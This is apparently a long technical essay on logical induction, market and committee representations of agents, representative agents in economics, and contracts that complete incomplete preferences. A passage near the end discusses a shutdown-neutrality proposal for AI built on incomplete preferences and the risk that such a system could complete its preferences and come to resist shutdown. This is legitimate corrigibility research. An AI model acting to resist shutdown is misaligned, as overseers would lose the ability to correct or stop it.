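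The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected this picture. LessWrong's entry *Radical Probabilism* describes his radical probabilism as a newer form of Bayesianism that breaks the tight link between conditional probability and updating. Demski writes that Jeffrey seemed uncomfortable with treating anything as 100% certain. Jeffrey's view keeps the requirement that beliefs at any one time obey the laws of probability, but drops the rest. Logical induction relaxes that requirement too, since its prices obey those laws only approximately at any given time.

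A logical inductor's prices often change on days when the deductive process has released nothing relevant to condition on. For example, a new trader may become active and bet on the pattern that prg(n) tends to be 2 when some other calculation gives 17. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this to the philosophical problem of old evidence. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. When Einstein's theory explained the discrepancy, physicists counted this strongly in its favour, but a perfect Bayesian would have considered Einstein's theory from the beginning and taken the evidence into account at once. A logical inductor can find new patterns in old data, as the physicists did, but it solves the problem only in a weak sense because it finds its "theories" by working through every efficient program.

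If beliefs can change without evidence, some constraint has to stop them from changing arbitrarily. In the market, the expected-price theorem provides part of that constraint. Prices may move for any reason, but in the long run they can't move in a direction that is expected under the market's own prices.

Dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ each day gives the conditional probability of φ given ψ. These conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for the original axioms with ψ added, provided that any result above 100% counts as 100%. The cap is necessary because the price of "φ and ψ" can exceed the price of ψ before the market has learned how "and" works for these sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a day on which "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. The criterion does not require the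 market to move to these conditional prices on the day it learns ψ.

### How little one day guarantees

On any given day, only finitely many traders are active in the constructed algorithm, and each trades finitely many sentences. MarketMaker sets the price of every other sentence to zero. So for all but finitely many sentences φ, both φ and its negation have price zero. Exactly one of them must be true, so their prices should sum to 1, and a sum of zero is as far from that as possible. If an active trader tried to buy both sentences, MarketMaker would have to price them, but until then they stay at zero.

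No single day is late enough for these prices to be accurate on every list of theorems. On any day N, some theorem is still priced at $0. A list with this theorem in position N and "1+1=2" everywhere else is easy to write out and contains only theorems, so provability induction applies to it. Yet on day N, the price of its Nth sentence is a full dollar too low.

The criterion is even more permissive than the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to zero. To prove this, they take a trader that exploits the altered market and build a copy for the original one. The copy has the altered prices built into its program and uses them wherever the trader's strategy refers to a price from an altered day. From the last alteration onwards the two make identical trades,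 so their net worths never differ by more than a fixed amount, and the copy exploits the original market.

Any finite record of prices could therefore be the beginning of a logical inductor. Observing a market for a million days can't show whether it satisfies the criterion, however unreasonable its prices have been.

This matters for anyone who wants to use such a market for a single decision. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent deciding whether to cooperate with another agent could use logical induction to update its confidence that the other will cooperate while it is still looking for a proof. That works in principle, but a single encounter involves one sentence on one day, and the theorems guarantee almost nothing about that case. They would apply to a long series of similar encounters, but only after an unknown number of them.

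### Why nobody can calculate the waiting time

One might hope to find a formula for how long the market takes to recognise a theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can do this. Suppose f(φ, ε) gave, for every theorem φ, a day after which the price of φ always stays above 1 − ε. A program could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

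- The first looks for a proof of φ.
- The second looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds, and the definition of f prevents the second from succeeding. If φ isn't a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps φ's limiting price below $1, so the second search succeeds. Either way, the program correctly decides whether φ is a theorem. But no program can do this for every sentence of a consistent theory that can describe computations, so f can't be computable.

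The same limit applies to efficient lists. A list that repeats φ forever is easy to write out, so a general method for calculating when provability induction takes effect would also give f. No such method can work for every theorem. The prices of many theorems may still rise quickly, and someone who studied one particular list might be able to prove a date by which provability induction takes effect on it.

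### A limit on total error but not on its timing

The constructed algorithm does limit each trader's total gain. Trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, counting trades from day k, when the trader starts. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state this limit, but it follows from the bounds they prove on TradingFirm's gains and losses. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144.

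Suppose this is the double-negation trader, which never loses money and so never reaches its budget. A gap of 10 cents between the prices of φ and ¬¬φ earns it 1 cent, so from day 10 onwards the gap can be 10 cents or more on at most 614,400 days. Those days might all come at the start or be scattered over billions of years. A trader's place on the list also depends on an arbitrary numbering of the programs. If this one were thirtieth instead of tenth, the maximum would be about a million times higher.

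For prg, slow proofs make the timing much worse. Suppose the tenth trader buys one share of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" whenever it costs less than 90 cents on day n, and waits for confirmation before buying another. Each purchase earns it at least 10 cents, so it can make fewer than 61,440 of them. If the deductive process confirms the nth sentence on day 2^n, a share bought on day 10 is confirmed on day 1,024, and a share bought on day 1,024 is confirmed on day 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits. Between those two days, the market can misprice every sentence on the list without this trader gaining anything more.

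Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader would profit faster. It might divide its money among many unconfirmed sentences. But they may all be false in some plausible world, so the trader's budget and past gains still limit how much it can stake before the proofs arrive. A market of Kelly bettors on the weather avoids this problem because every bet settles before the next one, so its regret bound is informative from the first day.

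More computing power each day might bring the prices to their limits in fewer days. Garrabrant and colleagues expect this trade-off for logical inductors in general, but they leave measuring it to later work. Even the running time of their own algorithm is not fully specified, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and searches through possible prices.

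## Can every inexploitable system be described as a group of traders?

The logical induction algorithm runs a market, but the logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can exploit a reasoner's prices. An algorithm with no traders in it might also meet this criterion. In 2019 John Wentworth proved that any prices that meet it are also the prices of some market that contains every efficient trader. The same year, in *Why Subagents?*, he argued for a parallel result about preferences, with a committee in place of the market.

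### The balancing trader

Suppose a reasoner posts prices every day and no efficient trader exploits them. We can give each efficient trader a budget and combine them all into one firm. At the reasoner's prices, the firm will usually place orders to buy some shares and sell others. Wentworth's market maker only sets prices and holds no shares, so another trader has to take the other side. He adds a balancing trader, which sells whatever the firm buys and buys whatever the firm sells. The trades then sum to zero, so the market clears at the reasoner's prices.

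For example, suppose a firm wants to buy 2.8 − 4p shares of a sentence at price p. If it were the only trader, the market would clear at 70 cents. If the reasoner's price is 60 cents, the firm wants 0.4 shares, and the balancing trader sells them.

The argument so far works for any prices, including absurd ones. Inexploitability matters because the balancing trader must also have a finite budget, and it loses exactly what the firm gains. If "1+1=2" cost 50 cents forever, a trader that bought a share every day would eventually exhaust the balancing trader's budget, however large.

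When no efficient trader exploits the prices, each trader in the firm has bounded gains. A trader whose losses reach its budget in some plausible world has to stop trading, so it makes only finitely many trades and its gains are finite. A trader that never reaches its budget has bounded losses, so its gains must also be bounded, or it would exploit the market.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, however, and their bounded gains can add up to an unbounded one. Wentworth requires the traders' budgets to have a finite total, which isn't quite enough. Suppose trader k spends 2^(−k) dollars on a share that turns out to be worth $1. Together the traders stake only $1, but their combined gains have no limit. This can happen in an inexploitable market if no efficient program can list the cheap shares, since then no single trader can buy them all. This is easy to fix by shrinking each trader's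 trades until the total gain is finite. The theorem allows this because it only requires every efficient trader to take part with some money. However, the right amount of shrinking may depend on all future prices.

If the firm's gains are limited, a balancing trader with a budget above that limit can always pay. In the logical induction algorithm, MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1, so a budget of $1 is enough.

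The converse follows from the same accounting. Suppose a market clears every day, its traders' budgets have a finite total, and it includes every efficient trader at every whole-dollar budget, perhaps scaled down. If one of those traders gained without limit, the others would have to lose without limit, which their budgets prevent. So prices meet the logical induction criterion exactly when some market of this kind produces them.

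### The price comes first

An obvious objection is that the balancing trader is defined from the prices it is supposed to help explain. If it takes the opposite side of the firm's trade at every price, the market clears at 60 cents, but it would also clear at 65 cents or at 10. The market therefore doesn't determine which price the reasoner posted.

A different rule avoids this. If the balancing trader sells exactly 0.4 shares at any price, the market clears only where 2.8 − 4p = 0.4, or 60 cents. But writing that rule requires already knowing the price.

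The balancing trader may also do most of the reasoning. Suppose the deductive process confirms the output of the slow program prg on input n by day n, and a reasoner with enormous computing power prices "prg(n) = 0" at $1 if it is true and $0 if it is false. Every trade in that sentence then breaks even, so no trader can exploit its price. Efficient traders who can see only that each output occurs a third of the time may still want to sell at $1 and buy at $0, and the balancing trader has to take the other side. Everything the reasoner knows beyond the patterns that efficient traders can find is therefore contained in the balancing trader, whose rule amounts to knowing the answer. The theorem still holds for this reasoner, but describing it as a market doesn't help explain how it thinks.

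### A committee of two

The second result starts with a diner choosing among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and pepperoni with mushroom. The diner prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, the diner keeps whichever they already have. These preferences are acyclic, which means that if an arrow is drawn from each pizza to every pizza the diner would trade it for, no path along the arrows returns to its starting point.

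The pizzas can be put in a line so that every arrow points forward, for example cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both. Wentworth calls a pizza's position in such a line its "weak utility". The line correctly predicts every swap the diner makes, but it also predicts a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, which the diner always refuses. Exchanging the two in the line makes it predict a swap from mushroom to pepperoni, which the diner also refuses.

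*Why Subagents?* replaces the diner with a two-member committee. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushroom, and the committee accepts a change only if it leaves neither of them worse off.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A swap from cheese to pepperoni helps the first member and leaves the second no worse off, so the committee accepts it. The first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second vetoes the reverse. The committee agrees with the diner on all twelve possible swaps.

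The smallest committee that reproduces an agent's preferences has as many members as the preferences' order dimension. This is the smallest number of complete rankings for which the agent prefers B to A exactly when every ranking puts B above A. The diner's preferences have order dimension 2. The two rankings disagree only about mushroom and pepperoni, the pair that the diner leaves unranked.

If the agent has finitely many options, a finite committee is always enough. Suppose the agent leaves two options, A and B, unranked, and we add an arrow from A to B. The new arrow can't complete a loop, because that would take an existing path from B to A, and then the agent would have ranked them. All the options can therefore be put in a line with B above A and every arrow pointing forward. Adding the opposite arrow instead gives a line with A above B. If each line is the ranking of one committee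 member, the two members together veto any swap between A and B. Repeating this for every unranked pair produces a committee that allows exactly the swaps the agent would make. With n options, it has at most n(n − 1) members.

Far fewer members are usually enough. In the 1950s Toshio Hiraguchi proved that n/2 members are enough for n options, if n is at least four. If olives become available, there are eight possible pizzas and the committee needs three members. Each further topping requires one more member, so with infinitely many toppings the committee would have to be infinite.

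Neither theorem covers an agent with both beliefs and preferences, because the traders in the first need no preferences and the committee members in the second have no beliefs. Wentworth conjectured that a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers could represent any inexploitable system that faces uncertainty, even one whose preferences depend on its history, but he left the problem open.

### Too many descriptions

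A diner who follows the single rule "accept a new pizza only if it has every topping that the old one has" makes the same twelve choices as the committee, yet the rule contains nothing like two parties with different tastes. People also leave options unranked because they lack information or haven't had time to compare them, so a missing preference is poor evidence of an internal disagreement.

The difference between containing a committee and merely choosing like one matters when we draw further conclusions from the description. For instance, real committee members might bargain. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that they could all gain by signing contracts, and withdraws Wentworth's earlier claim that incomplete preferences need not lead to a dominated strategy. A diner's choices can still be described as a committee's after that correction, but the diner may not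 contain any members who could sign a contract.

Different committees can also make the same choices. Suppose both members like both toppings. The first assigns utilities of 0 to cheese, 1 to mushroom, 2 to pepperoni and 3 to both toppings, and the second reverses the values for mushroom and pepperoni. This committee also agrees with the diner on all twelve swaps. But the two committees respond differently to an offer to trade a pepperoni pizza for a coin toss between a pizza with both toppings and one with only mushroom. In the original committee, the pepperoni member refuses because their expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.5. The new committee accepts because the first member expects 2 either way and the second gains. Choices between lotteries can therefore distinguish committees that ordinary swaps can't, as long as the members judge a lottery by its expected utility.

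Different markets can also produce the same price. Two Kelly bettors with $50 each and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 produce a price of 60 cents for rain, and so do two with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3. After one rainy day, an observer could tell the markets apart, because the first price moves to 66.7 cents and the second to 75. An observer who knew that all the traders were Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs could work out exactly how much money was behind each belief from the prices after every possible run of weather. Without such a restriction, prices can't determine which traders exist, since adding two traders whose trades always cancel, for example, changes no price. Even the prices of a market known to fit the restriction are the same as those a single Bayesian who weighed the same hypotheses would post.

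Whether an agent's preferences are acyclic also depends on how its states are defined. When an agent's choices depend on how it reached its current state, *Why Subagents?* splits that state in two, so that each new state has fixed preferences. This is reasonable for a traveller whose next destination depends on the route so far. But the method also applies to an agent that pays a cent for each of three swaps that bring it back to its original pizza, repeats this lap 1,000 times, and then stops. Its future choices depend on the lap it is on, so each lap gets its own states. The preferences now lead from one lap to the next and never back, so they are acyclic and a committee can represent them, even though the agent has paid $30 to end up with the pizza it started with. To exclude cases like this, somebody has to decide in advance which differences between states are real.

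### What the theorems are good for

These objections are decisive against reading either theorem as a discovery about mechanism. They are much weaker against the descriptive reading, in which a committee, like a utility function, is a way to describe an agent's behaviour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees only that suitable numbers exist, not that the agent stores one for each outcome. Wentworth's later *Selection Theorems* (2021) takes this view of the committee result and grants that the result reveals very little about internal architecture. It claims that any strategy that doesn't fit the committee form is strictly worse than some other strategy, so selection should favour the other one, all else being equal.

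The description also doesn't fit every system. If the states are fixed in advance, most patterns of preference contain cycles. If an agent ranks each pair of ten options by tossing a coin, the chance that its preferences contain no cycle is about one in ten million. Inexploitability also rules out some systems, such as any market that forever prices rain and no rain at 60 cents each.

The price theorem is useful to mathematicians even if no reasoner contains a balancing trader. Any result about prices that holds in every market with a finite total budget and all the efficient traders also holds for every logical inductor, whatever algorithm it runs. The committee theorem similarly lets economists study incomplete preferences using ordinary utility functions, one for each committee member.

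### Evidence of real parts

To show that an agent actually contains a group of traders, rather than only behaving as if it did, we need either to look inside it or to have a reason why only one kind of mechanism would have developed. One such reason comes from evolution. If an organism consists of several parts that each pursue a goal and can veto changes, its preferences remain acyclic after a mutation that alters a goal or adds a part. A mutation to some other mechanism will probably create cyclic preferences, which waste resources. Evolution should therefore improve a group of such parts more easily than a mechanism that only behaves like one.

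The argument is plausible, but it supports a single optimiser just as well. An organism that scores every option on one scale and accepts only improvements also keeps acyclic preferences when a mutation changes the scale. The argument favours several parts only if organisms gain something from having incomplete or history-dependent preferences.

A theorem can sometimes show that good performance requires a certain internal structure. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), an agent sees a history of observations and bets on whether an event will follow a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. The best bet succeeds 80% of the time in each case. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so it averages 50%, a loss of 37.5% of the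 achievable success. Any agent that loses less than this on average must have a memory that distinguishes them.

Nayebi extends the result to tasks that come in separate blocks, and calls the consequence "informational modularity". As average losses shrink towards zero, the agent's memory has to keep the confident distinctions that matter in every block, though the guarantee is looser for blocks that seldom come up. This constrains the agent's internals, which neither of Wentworth's theorems does. But it only constrains what information the memory holds, and a single undivided memory could hold all of it, so the theorem doesn't require separate parts, let alone parts with their own goals or money. The agent also never has to remember a difference that no task tests.

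In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) look for limits on which coalitions can exist. They represent each part of a neural network as a probability distribution over outcomes, and treat the logarithm of an outcome's probability as the value the part places on it. To combine the parts, they raise each distribution to the power of its weight, multiply the results and rescale. A part benefits if outcomes drawn from the combined distribution are worth more to it on average than outcomes drawn from its own.

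With only two possible outcomes, two parts with different distributions provably can't both benefit. The combined probability lies between the parts' own, and each part wants its favourite outcome to be more likely than it is under that part's own distribution. With three or more outcomes, every part can benefit. Suppose one part gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the other gives them 90%, 1% and 9%. Combined with equal weights, they give about 94%, 3% and 3%. Their shared favourite has gained probability from the outcomes they disagree about, and both parts are better off.

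If the combined distribution were instead a weighted average of the parts' distributions, it could never make one part better off without making another worse off. The price in a market of Kelly bettors is such an average, so those bettors can't form a coalition that benefits everyone in this sense. This would be a serious problem if the traders wanted their predictions to come true, as Lee and colleagues assume by treating probability as value. But a trader who expects rain may not want it, so the result doesn't count against the market as a model of belief.

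Their requirement that every part benefit gives a representation more content. Without it, one could propose any distribution as the first part of a network and then solve for a second part that makes up the difference, much as Wentworth solves for the balancing trader. The requirement rules out many of these decompositions, but it doesn't establish that a given network contains any of those that remain.

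The most direct test would be to change one suspected part and check whether behaviour changes as the model predicts. In a market of Kelly bettors, moving money from a trader who doubts that it will rain to one who expects it should raise the price of a bet on rain. Disabling the pepperoni member of the diner's committee should make the diner accept mushroom in exchange for pepperoni, while still refusing the reverse. A diner who follows the single rule about toppings might have no such part to disable. But if the diner applies that rule by checking each topping separately, and damage to one check leaves the other working, then the committee is a fair description of the mechanism.

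## Does a market behave as if it had one set of preferences?

A market gives more weight to richer traders, so its choices can change when wealth moves between traders, even if no trader's preferences change. Suppose Alice always spends 90% of her wealth on a good X and the rest on a good Y, while Bob spends 10% on X and 90% on Y. Both goods cost $1 a unit. If Alice has $80 and Bob has $20, they buy 72 + 2 = 74 units of X. If Alice has $20 and Bob has $80, they buy 18 + 8 = 26 units.

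Alice and Bob each maximise a utility function, but no single utility function explains what they buy together. Alice's is 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y, where x and y are the quantities of goods X and Y she buys, and Bob's has the weights swapped. At first Alice has $80, Bob has $20, X costs $1.10 and Y costs $1, and together they buy 67.3 X and 26 Y. Then Alice loses $60 to Bob in a bet, the two prices swap, and they buy 26 X and 67.3 Y. Indifference between the two baskets can't explain these choices, because each time the pair spends $100 when the other basket would have cost about $96, leaving money to buy more of both goods.

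Before the bet, they could have bought the basket that is mostly Y for $95.87 and kept $4.13, but they turned it down. After the bet, they turned down the basket that is mostly X on the same terms. A single buyer who always wants more could not make both choices, because each would show that she strictly preferred the basket she bought to the other.

### Wealth as hidden state

Knowing the prices and everything the market owns might not be enough to predict its choices. Suppose a third trader, Carol, spends half her money on each good. In one market, Carol owns everything, 50 X and 50 Y. In another, Alice and Bob have $50 each, so Alice holds 45 X and 5 Y while Bob holds 5 X and 45 Y. Both markets own 50 of each good, and in both a unit of X trades for a unit of Y.

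An outsider offers each market 40 X in exchange for 20 Y. Carol accepts because her utility rises with the product of her two quantities, which the trade would raise from 2,500 to 2,700. Alice and Bob refuse because the trade would leave them with only 30 Y between them, and Bob would be worse off even if Alice gave him all her X and Y.

This uses the rule in *Why Subagents?* that a market takes an outside offer if its members can share the proceeds so that none of them loses. Under that rule, a market never redistributes its wealth without an outside offer, because some member would lose money. The market therefore has no preference between two wealth distributions and keeps whichever it has, as the diner kept whichever pizza was already on the table.

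Wealth is hidden state in a betting market too, but there it can be harmless. At a price of p, the total number of shares that Kelly bettors demand is

W(P − p)/(p(1 − p)),

where W is the traders' total wealth and P is their wealth-weighted mean belief. One Kelly bettor with all the money and the belief P would demand exactly the same amount. When bets settle, P changes as Bayes' rule would change it, so an outsider who offers bets to this market can't distinguish it from a single bettor who learns. If traders disagree only about facts, a shift of wealth between them looks like learning. If they disagree about what they want, the same shift looks like a change of taste.

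### When one buyer could stand in for the market

Economists call a single utility maximiser whose choices would match a whole market's a representative agent. In 1953 Terence Gorman worked out when one exists regardless of how the money is divided. Moving a dollar from one trader to another must not change what they buy in total, so at any given prices everyone must spend an extra dollar in the same way. Trader i's demand must therefore have the form

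a_i + b × w_i,

where w_i is her wealth, a_i and b depend on prices, and a_i can differ between traders but b can't.

This leaves some room for differences in taste. Suppose Alice first buys 10 X and Bob first buys 10 Y, and each then splits the remaining money evenly between the goods. With $50 each and both prices at $1, Alice buys 30 X and Bob buys 20. If $20 moves from Bob to Alice, she buys 40 and he buys 10, so the total is still 50. With their original tastes, every dollar that moves from Bob to Alice adds 80 cents to their combined spending on X.

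Gorman's condition is demanding because the same representative agent has to describe the market however wealth is redistributed. Even if we fix what each trader owns and ask only how the market responds to prices, price changes still redistribute wealth. For example, a farmer who owns wheat gets richer when wheat becomes more expensive. Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little fixing ownership restricts the market's response to prices.

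Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu studied excess demand, the amount of each good that traders want beyond what they own. If every trader has a standard utility function, total excess demand varies continuously with prices. It stays the same if all prices double, and its total value is always zero, because each trader spends exactly what her goods are worth. They found almost no other restriction. Any function of prices with these properties matches the total excess demand of some group of ordinary utility maximisers, except where a price is too close to zero. The group needs no more traders than there are goods. Traders in such a market may together want more wheat as its price rises, and the market may clear at several sets of prices.

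These theorems show that an observer can't infer that a market has a coherent set of preferences just because every trader in it does. They establish only what is possible, and the traders involved may need unusual tastes and holdings, so the theorems don't show that actual markets behave erratically.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* searched the economics literature with a colleague for a general proof that markets have no utility function, and reported finding nothing general enough to be useful. The commenter suspects that economists use "representative agent" for someone whose tastes resemble a typical trader's, which is one common use of the phrase. Alice and Bob's two baskets are still enough to show that a market need not have a utility function over total quantities of goods. The example doesn't settle whether a market could have one over something more detailed, such as who owns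 what.

### Free money

Nate Soares, a researcher in AI alignment, raised that possibility with Wentworth. A market can perfectly well care whether Alice or Bob receives the peppers, he argued, and someone who looks only at the total number of peppers will then mistake an ordinary preference for hidden state. Wentworth replied that a market still doesn't behave like one agent when its preferences cover who gets what. Suppose someone offers the market two trades:

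- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes one trade and Bob vetoes the other. If they accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have what he started with. They have passed up a free gain, although nobody has pumped money out of them.

Soares's answer depends on the difference between these two failures. A system that avoids money pumps never trades its way to having less than it started with. To behave like a utility maximiser, it must also never pass up a certain gain. An agent that refuses to give 1 mushroom for 1 pepper, and also refuses to give 1 pepper for 2 mushrooms, can't be pumped, but it ends up with one mushroom fewer than if it had accepted both trades. Soares expects capable traders to avoid this. Alice and Bob would accept both offers, Alice would give Bob a pepper, and each would end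 up a pepper ahead.

They can do this even if they aren't allowed to pay each other. Suppose the market will receive one of two offers with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other their positions are reversed. If each of them decides after seeing the offer, the one who would lose a dollar vetoes it. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain about $500,000.

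Wentworth accepted this for markets of highly capable traders but was unsure how far it extends to weaker ones. He noted that the pancreas and the thalamus, for example, both draw on the body's energy supply but cannot negotiate a side deal.

### A contract over pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* generalizes Soares's objection into an argument that groups with incomplete preferences gain by completing them. Its example is a committee of two, David and John, who share a pizza and must both agree to any swap.

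| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. It can't rank anchovy against either topping, because John vetoes any swap to anchovy and David vetoes any swap away from it.

Suppose David and John will start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2. If they get mushroom, somebody will offer to swap it for anchovy, and if they get anchovy, somebody will offer to swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes in place they keep what they have, so David expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and John expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they instead sign a contract in advance to drop both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, so David expects (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and John expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2. With the contract, the committee ranks pepperoni above anchovy and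 anchovy above mushroom, so a single utility function can describe its preferences.

The same contract would be bad for David if the starting chances were 1/4 for mushroom and 3/4 for anchovy, because he would often lose an anchovy pizza and rarely gain one. Adding a lottery solves this. John always drops his veto, and a random draw made when they sign decides whether David drops his.

| Chance that David drops his veto | David expects | John expects |
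|---|---|---|
| No contract | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1/6 | 2.88 | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 2.75 | 1.50 |
| 2/3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.50 |

Both gain at any chance between 1/6 and 2/3. At 1/3, they get anchovy as often as they would without a contract, and the only change is that they get pepperoni instead of mushroom a quarter of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any three options A, B and C where the group prefers B to A but can't rank C against either. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. The group adds a preference for C over A with one probability, and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more frequent, and raising the second makes it less frequent. Both effects are continuous, so some pair of probabilities leaves the frequency of C unchanged, and overall B replaces A some of the time.

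If no such trio exists, they show that the options fall into sets. The group can't rank options within a set against each other, but it can rank any two sets. Giving every option in a set the same utility then describes the group's choices, provided the group needs some small inducement to swap between options with equal utility. Even the pizza lottery produces this result when David keeps his veto, because pepperoni and anchovy are unranked against each other but both rank above mushroom.

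The diner from *Why Subagents?* already fits this description, since pepperoni and mushroom were the only unranked pair, and every other pizza was better than both or worse than both. But suppose the diner also can't rank mushroom against pepperoni plus a cent. Then pepperoni plus a cent, plain pepperoni and mushroom form a strongly incomplete trio. Contracts can therefore help whenever a small improvement to one of two unranked options leaves them unranked.

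*Why Not Subagents?* has an alternative title for economists, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", and the example of Alice and Bob shows why it fits. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of them gets $80 and which gets $20. With their logarithmic utilities, each values this gamble no more than a sure $40. They can insure each other so that both get $50. They will then buy 50 X at equal prices however the coin lands, so the insurance has removed the hidden state. They must sign the contract before the toss, because whoever already has the $80 has no reason to give up $30.

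Most economists deny that real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell ask why, then, nobody is getting rich by arranging the missing contracts for a share of the gains. One possible answer is that the contracts cost more to arrange than they are worth.

### Where the contract can fail

A lottery can appeal to both David and John only if they roughly agree about which offers are coming. David gains 2 when mushroom becomes anchovy and loses 1 when anchovy becomes pepperoni. John loses 1 from the first swap and gains 2 from the second. For both to gain in expectation, John's odds of starting with mushroom must be less than four times David's. If David thinks the chance is 10% and John thinks it is 50%, their odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, a factor of nine, so no lottery appeals to both.

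Wentworth and Lorell note that people with different beliefs can also bet or buy insurance, which might rescue the contract. But bets can bring the hidden state back. Suppose Alice and Bob bet on a coin just as the two Kelly bettors did on rain, with $50 each and beliefs in heads of 0.8 and 0.4. After heads, Alice has $66.67 and together they spend $63 on X. After tails, she has $25 and they spend $30. Both wanted the bet, and neither passed up a gain by their own beliefs. Yet the market's demand for X now depends on a coin that has nothing to do with X. A single buyer would behave like this only if the coin changed how much she liked X.

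David and John think carefully about future offers when they sign the contract, but when they trade, they consider only whether the new pizza is better than the old one. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent, though it makes sense if a designer or evolution chose the preferences of a short-sighted system in advance. If David and John also think ahead while trading, they may want a mushroom pizza because vegetarians will swap a better one for it. The mushroom pizza's trading value falls as time runs out, so the contract has to specify a policy that changes over time, not a fixed ranking of pizzas.

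The gains also depend on how the offers are linked. If a mushroom pizza that becomes anchovy can then become pepperoni, dropping both vetoes always leaves them with pepperoni. David then expects 2, no better than without a contract, so only John gains. A lottery fixes this too. If David drops his veto half the time, he expects 2.5 and John expects 2. But nothing can help if one of the offers never comes. A commenter gives the example of choosing between two people's lives, where no later trade can compensate the person who died.

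Once John and David know which pizza they have, one of them always wants to break the contract. If it is mushroom, John has to accept anchovy and lose 1, and if it is anchovy, David has to accept pepperoni and lose 1. The contract is worth signing only if something will make the loser keep to it, such as a court, a reputation or an irreversible change to the loser's preferences.

**Bargaining.** David wants his chance of dropping the veto to be close to 1/6, and John wants it close to 2/3. Their utilities don't determine an answer, because each person's scale is arbitrary and so they can't just maximise the sum. Soares suggests that the group also needs a shared idea of fairness, such as giving each person half of the most they could hope to gain. That gives a chance of 5/12, with gains of 0.19 for David and 0.38 for John. Rescaling either person's utility would not change that chance.

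Such a rule requires them to know each other's utilities. If David can exaggerate how much he loves anchovy, he may hold out for better terms until the deal collapses. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary, unsubsidized scheme can in general ensure that every worthwhile trade happens. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that bargaining may break down, and treat this as the only way a group that can freely make contracts could stay in a position every member would prefer to leave.

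When the contract works, the group has one set of preferences from then on, but its new utility function depends on the members' earlier circumstances. If David and John had expected different offers, they would have chosen a different lottery. If Alice had expected to be richer than Bob, their insurance would have left her with more than $50, and the market would have preferred X more strongly.

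### Planning ahead instead of signing

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build an AI system that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. If the system can't rank being switched off against staying on, it may have no reason to use resources to bring about either. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is a problem for this proposal because it implies that such a system might complete its own preferences.

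In a comment on their post, Thornley objected that they had considered only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, vetoing any swap that some member dislikes. He suggested another, the Caprice Rule. An agent should reject a sequence of trades if another available sequence ends with something at least as good by all the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose freely among the remaining sequences.

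Suppose the agent has a mushroom pizza and knows it can swap the mushroom for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. Pepperoni scores higher than mushroom on both utility functions, so under the rule the agent can't keep the mushroom. It takes the anchovy and may then keep it or swap it for pepperoni. The agent never ends up with a pizza that scores lower on both functions than one it could have had, and it still doesn't rank anchovy against pepperoni.

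An agent that can't see the later offer may keep the mushroom. Thornley argued that such an agent has no reason to change its preferences, because it doesn't know what it missed, and that an agent that can see the offer doesn't need to change them. He accepted that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but pointed out that in the traditional conclusion, the agent itself discovers that it must maximise utility.

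Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answered by applying the rule to lotteries. Suppose that if the agent swaps mushroom for anchovy, it has a probability r of later being offered a swap to pepperoni, which it would accept. This plan is worth 3 − r by David's utilities, while keeping the mushroom is worth 1. The plan is worth 1 + 2r by John's utilities, while keeping the mushroom is worth 2. The rule requires the first swap if r is at least 1/2. If r is below 1/2, the agent may swap or keep the mushroom, because the plan is better by David's utilities but worse by John's.

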